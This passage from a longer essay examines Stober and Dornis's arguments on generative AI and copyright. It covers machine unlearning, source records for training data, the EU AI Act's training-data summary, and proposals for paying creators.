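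American judges also use "transformative" differently from Stober, asking whether the copying serves a new purpose. Stober and Dornis describe two 2025 rulings in lawsuits that book authors brought against Anthropic and Meta. The judges treated training as transformative because it served to build general-purpose language models rather than substitutes for the books. A model could pass this test even if everything it wrote was unoriginal. Stober's worry that models produce more of the same is closer to a warning from Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, that language models can flood the market with millions of competing works. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of such harm.

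Stober said in December 2024 that he could not yet see any transformative ability in the current models, and that perhaps nobody had trained them for it. If a model produced something surprising, he thought that an outside influence, such as a very creative prompt, had probably triggered it, and that the creativity was not in the model itself. He believed that AI would one day create really new things, but said this would need "quite different approaches".

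Less than two years later, AI produced something new in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. According to Aaronson, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

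No training collection could have contained this proof, because nobody had found one. "Multiplying the same content" describes it poorly, and a creative prompt does little to explain it. People had posed the conjecture and could ask for a proof, but they lacked the construction.

Stober was talking about art, however, not mathematics. Software can check each step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a song is artistically new, so a model might go far beyond its training data in mathematics and still write conventional songs. The proof refutes a general claim that AI can only recombine what people have already done, but it leaves Stober's view of artistic novelty largely untested.

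His prediction about new approaches is harder to assess because he did not describe them. Developers now commonly take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further by rewarding correct solutions. This goes beyond imitating the training data, but it builds on the same kind of model, and OpenAI had already released a system trained this way in September 2024. If he meant a break with language models, the prediction has not come true so far.

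The proof is a bigger problem for his argument about TDM, which relied on the claim that generative training yields no new insights. He could reply that the insight came later, when somebody used the model, but the same is true of software that learns from patients' scans and later helps a doctor recognise a tumour, and Dornis gives medical diagnostics as an example of genuine mining. Dornis's own premise is safer because developers train models on the wording of other people's novels whether or not those models discover anything.

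## The 2025 proposals: fairness to creators and records of sources

In the December 2024 interview for Initiative Urheberrecht's magazine, the editors asked whether developers could remove works from their models if one of the pending lawsuits succeeded. Stober replied that there was unfortunately no way to remove data from an existing model. A developer would have to build completely new ones, which he called "an insanely expensive affair". About two months later he published an article on keeping track of what goes into a model, which is a much cheaper task.

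### Removing works from a trained model

Removing a song is hard because training on it changes parameters that thousands of other texts also change, and every later adjustment starts from values that the song helped to set. To subtract the song exactly, a developer would have to know how the rest of the training would have gone without it, and the only sure way to find out is to repeat the training.

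Researchers call the search for shortcuts machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into portions, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal portions, deleting a text that occurs in only one of them means repeating about 5% of the training. But each model then learns from less data, and a famous song will probably appear in most of the portions. The method also doesn't help with models that developers have already trained in the usual way.

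Other methods train an existing model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted text, but they often hide the text without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) by rounding the parameters of models trained this way, a common way to save memory. With methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of what they should have forgotten, and 83% after coarse rounding. The extra training had changed the parameters so little that rounding largely undid it. For example, if training moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49, both values might round to 0.5.

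Bruce W. Lee and colleagues had more success in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They partly scrambled the parameters of a copy of a treated model, then trained the copy to imitate the treated model's output. In small experiments with language and arithmetic, the copy resisted attempts to bring the knowledge back as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data did, and the method used 60 to 80% of the computing power needed for retraining.

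Stober's "no way" was therefore too absolute, but he was right about the cost. A developer would also have to show that the removal had worked. *Generative KI im Spiegel des Urheberrechts* (Suilmann, 2024) reports that someone asked about unlearning after a talk by the deep-learning researcher Jakob Uszkoreit at a Berlin conference. The answer was that it is much harder to show that a model does not store something than that it does.

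Filters require fewer resources and either block suspicious prompts or compare each answer with known works before the user sees it. Stober and Dornis consider them hard to scale and unable to catch everything. Filters also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they would not have helped OpenAI against the Munich court's finding that the models themselves contained the lyrics.

A developer that loses in court would not necessarily have to retrain its model immediately, however. It could buy a licence, or withdraw the model and leave the disputed works out of the next one. Developers often replace their models anyway. But a developer can leave works out only if it can find them in its data.

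### Recording a web page

Stober's article "Possibilities of source documentation and information for generative AI systems" is dated 28 February 2025. He wrote it alone, unlike the study, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's *Overview of publications in english* (2025). In the abstract, which Initiative Urheberrecht published, he sets aside the dispute over the TDM exception. He argues that rights holders can assert their claims, however far these extend, only if providers document their sources and give rights holders a way to request this information. He covers both the pages that providers scrape for training and those that a system retrieves while answering a question.

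Scraping software needs a page's address to download it, so the provider already has the most important information. In their overview article, Stober and Dornis recommend keeping at least the address and the time of the download, along with any information about the work that came with the file.

Suppose a travel writer publishes an article about winter ferries on her own website, and an AI company's software downloads it at 14:07 on 3 March. The software adds a numbered line to a record, listing the article's address, the date and time of the download, the title and her name. The company keeps that number attached to the text while it filters the data and removes duplicates. When it trains a model, it notes which lines it used. Without this last step, the record would show only that the company had collected the article, which it might have discarded before training.

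In June, a user asks the company's chatbot whether the ferries run in January, and the system fetches the article to answer. The training record cannot show this use, because the model may never have trained on the article. The system therefore has to write a second entry with the article's address, the time and a note that it used the article for an answer.

The writer can then enter the name of her website in a search form to see which pages the company downloaded and when, which models it trained on them, and how often its chatbot consulted them. She doesn't need to see the users' questions. If she had reserved her rights in February, the date of 3 March is evidence that the company ignored the reservation. If she hadn't, she can do so now or offer a licence.

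Stober calls such documentation "trivial" in many cases, especially for web sources. A simple calculation supports this, since five billion lines of 200 bytes each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The larger LAION collection is a published list of about that length.

A record of this kind might have changed *Like Company v Google*, in which there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A search of the record could have shown whether it had.

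But a web address identifies only one place, and a work may appear in many. If a travel portal has copied the ferry article, the company's record contains the portal's address, so the writer won't find the copy by searching for her own website. To find such copies, the company would have to compare texts, which takes more computing and some judgement about how similar two texts must be to count as copies.

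### Recordings and bought datasets

Much training material has no web address. Stober and Dornis mention digitised works, audio copied from CDs and recorded broadcasts, which often come with nothing to identify the rights holder. For licensed or digitised music, they recommend standard codes such as the ISRC, which identifies a particular recording, and the ISWC, which identifies the composition.

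If the codes are missing, software can calculate an audio fingerprint, a compact description of how a recording sounds, and look for a match in a public database such as MusicBrainz or AcoustID. But a fingerprint usually identifies one recording, and a cover of the same song will sound different, so a songwriter would still need a link from each recording to the composition.

Even a source's recorded address can stop working. AudioSet, a collection of more than two million ten-second sound clips, identifies its sources by their YouTube video IDs. Stober and Dornis report that someone who downloaded it again in 2023 could recover only about 84% of the clips in its balanced training and evaluation sets because the other videos were no longer available.

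Developers also use datasets that others compiled. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, pointed out in its *Whitepaper zu Urheberrecht und generativer KI* (2024), before Stober's article appeared, that buying data from third parties affects how well a developer can document and trace it. This is a fair objection for existing datasets, but buyers of new ones can insist that the seller supply the record with the data, as buyers of many other goods already do.

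### Trade secrets and the AI Act's summary

Hornschuh, the alliance's spokesman, said in Initiative Urheberrecht's announcement of the article that record labels, YouTube and now AI providers had always said that they could not provide the information and that doing so would endanger their trade secrets. Stober's article responds to the first objection but does much less to counter the second, because information that is easy to disclose can still be valuable to a competitor.

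Rivals could learn from a complete list of sources which data a company considers worth having. The search form in the ferry example would reveal far less, especially if people first had to prove that they controlled the website they asked about. Website owners already prove this to search engines by placing a code on their site. I suspect that providers worry more about liability than about rivals or the price of storage, because a good record also lists possible claimants, with dates.

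The EU's AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models a much lighter duty. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train new models. According to the Act's recitals, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take trade secrets into account. In its July 2025 template, the European Commission asks larger providers to name the main public datasets they used and the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content.

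If a provider scraped ten million domains, it would therefore name one million, and the travel writer's small website would probably not be among them. A newspaper publisher might find its domain on the list, but would not learn which articles the provider took or when. The summary also covers only training, so it would not show that the chatbot had consulted the ferry article in June.

According to Suilmann, the law professor Anna Bernzen told the Berlin conference in 2024 that the value of the new duty would depend on how detailed the summary had to be. In their overview article, Stober and Dornis call the wording vague and warn that providers might comply with descriptions too general to trace anything. The template rules out the vaguest descriptions because it requires names, but it gives only a rough idea of what a model was trained on. Someone who wants to enforce a right in a particular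 work still needs something like Stober's record.

### Advice to music researchers

Stober first presented the overview article's main points in an online talk at the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval. As an experiment, he and Dornis then had ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 turn the transcript into a first draft, which they say they changed significantly. They disclose this, but using chatbots is a strange way to write an article that urges others to get permission for their training data.

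Stober and Dornis advise researchers to obtain express permission before they collect or use data to train generative models, even if their colleagues lawfully assembled the dataset for analysis. They say that anyone who wants to share a trained model should use only data that they may also share, because the model may have memorized some of it. Alternatively, they suggest keeping the model private, as many companies do. That avoids one legal risk, but elsewhere in the article they complain that limited access to models is slowing research on memorization.

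They also want papers to include an ethics statement naming the sources of the data and explaining how the artists consented. Their argument for better records is partly scientific. Bob Sturm used fingerprinting, among other methods, to examine GTZAN, a popular collection of 1,000 audio clips, and found repeated, mislabelled and distorted recordings. If the same recording is in both the training data and the test data, a model looks better than it is. Repetition also encourages memorization, so removing duplicates reduces both problems.

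Stober and Dornis cite the MTG-Jamendo dataset as a good example. It has more than 55,000 tracks under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse on stated conditions. The dataset proves that researchers can work with documented music, but not that a company could build a competitive song generator that way. Suno told an American court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet.

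The authors ask, without making a recommendation, whether music researchers should accept sponsorship from companies that engage in "massive infringement" and whether the society should ban papers whose datasets lack proper documentation. A ban would mainly affect academics, since companies can train models without publishing papers.

At the end of the article, they say researchers should give people a chance to "provide or withdraw consent". This is hard to reconcile with Stober's answer in the magazine. An artist who withdraws consent after training can keep a work out of the next model, but if the data cannot be removed, withdrawing consent does not affect the current one. Consent therefore matters most before training, as does the record artists can use to find out whom to approach.

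### Consent and payment

Initiative Urheberrecht's representatives go further than Stober. Hornschuh said US corporations had stolen European creators' intellectual property. Katharina Uppenbrink, the initiative's managing director, wrote in her editorial for the magazine that a carpentry workshop pays for its wood as well as staff, energy and rent, so AI companies should pay licence fees for their raw material too. In a statement to the Bundestag, Initiative Urheberrecht said companies could license and pay for training uses flexibly.

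Stober has criticized the companies strongly, from his 2023 Berlin lecture to the phrase "massive infringement" in 2025. But in the overview article, he and Dornis ask for permission, attribution and practices that satisfy everyone involved. They don't set a price or propose a tariff, levy or way to distribute money. Stober is not known to have endorsed any payment model, and his wish for fairness is compatible with several arrangements, including free use with artists' consent.

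Even a perfect record of sources would not settle who should receive money, or how much. Senftleben expects AI companies to negotiate with large publishers and producers and to pass over small rights holders, because so many separate deals would cost too much. The travel writer might learn exactly what a company had taken and still get no reply to her offer of a licence. Senftleben would have providers pay for output that would qualify for copyright if a human had made it, with collecting societies distributing the money. De la Durantaye wants lawmakers to ensure that rights holders receive a share of the value that AI creates wherever it threatens to replace their work. The legal scholar Josef Drexl prefers a levy on commercial AI providers that is not tied to the use of particular works, according to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. Collecting societies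 would add the money to what they already pay authors, based on the previous five years. Authors would not have to prove anything, and even those whose works no company had used would benefit, since they face the same competition. Drexl's levy could work without a record of sources, but it would not help an author who wants to refuse the use of their work. Richly (2025) reports in *Generative KI*, Initiative Urheberrecht's policy paper, that many authors reject a flat payment under the motto "allowed, but paid" if they cannot object to the use or be sure that the sum is adequate.
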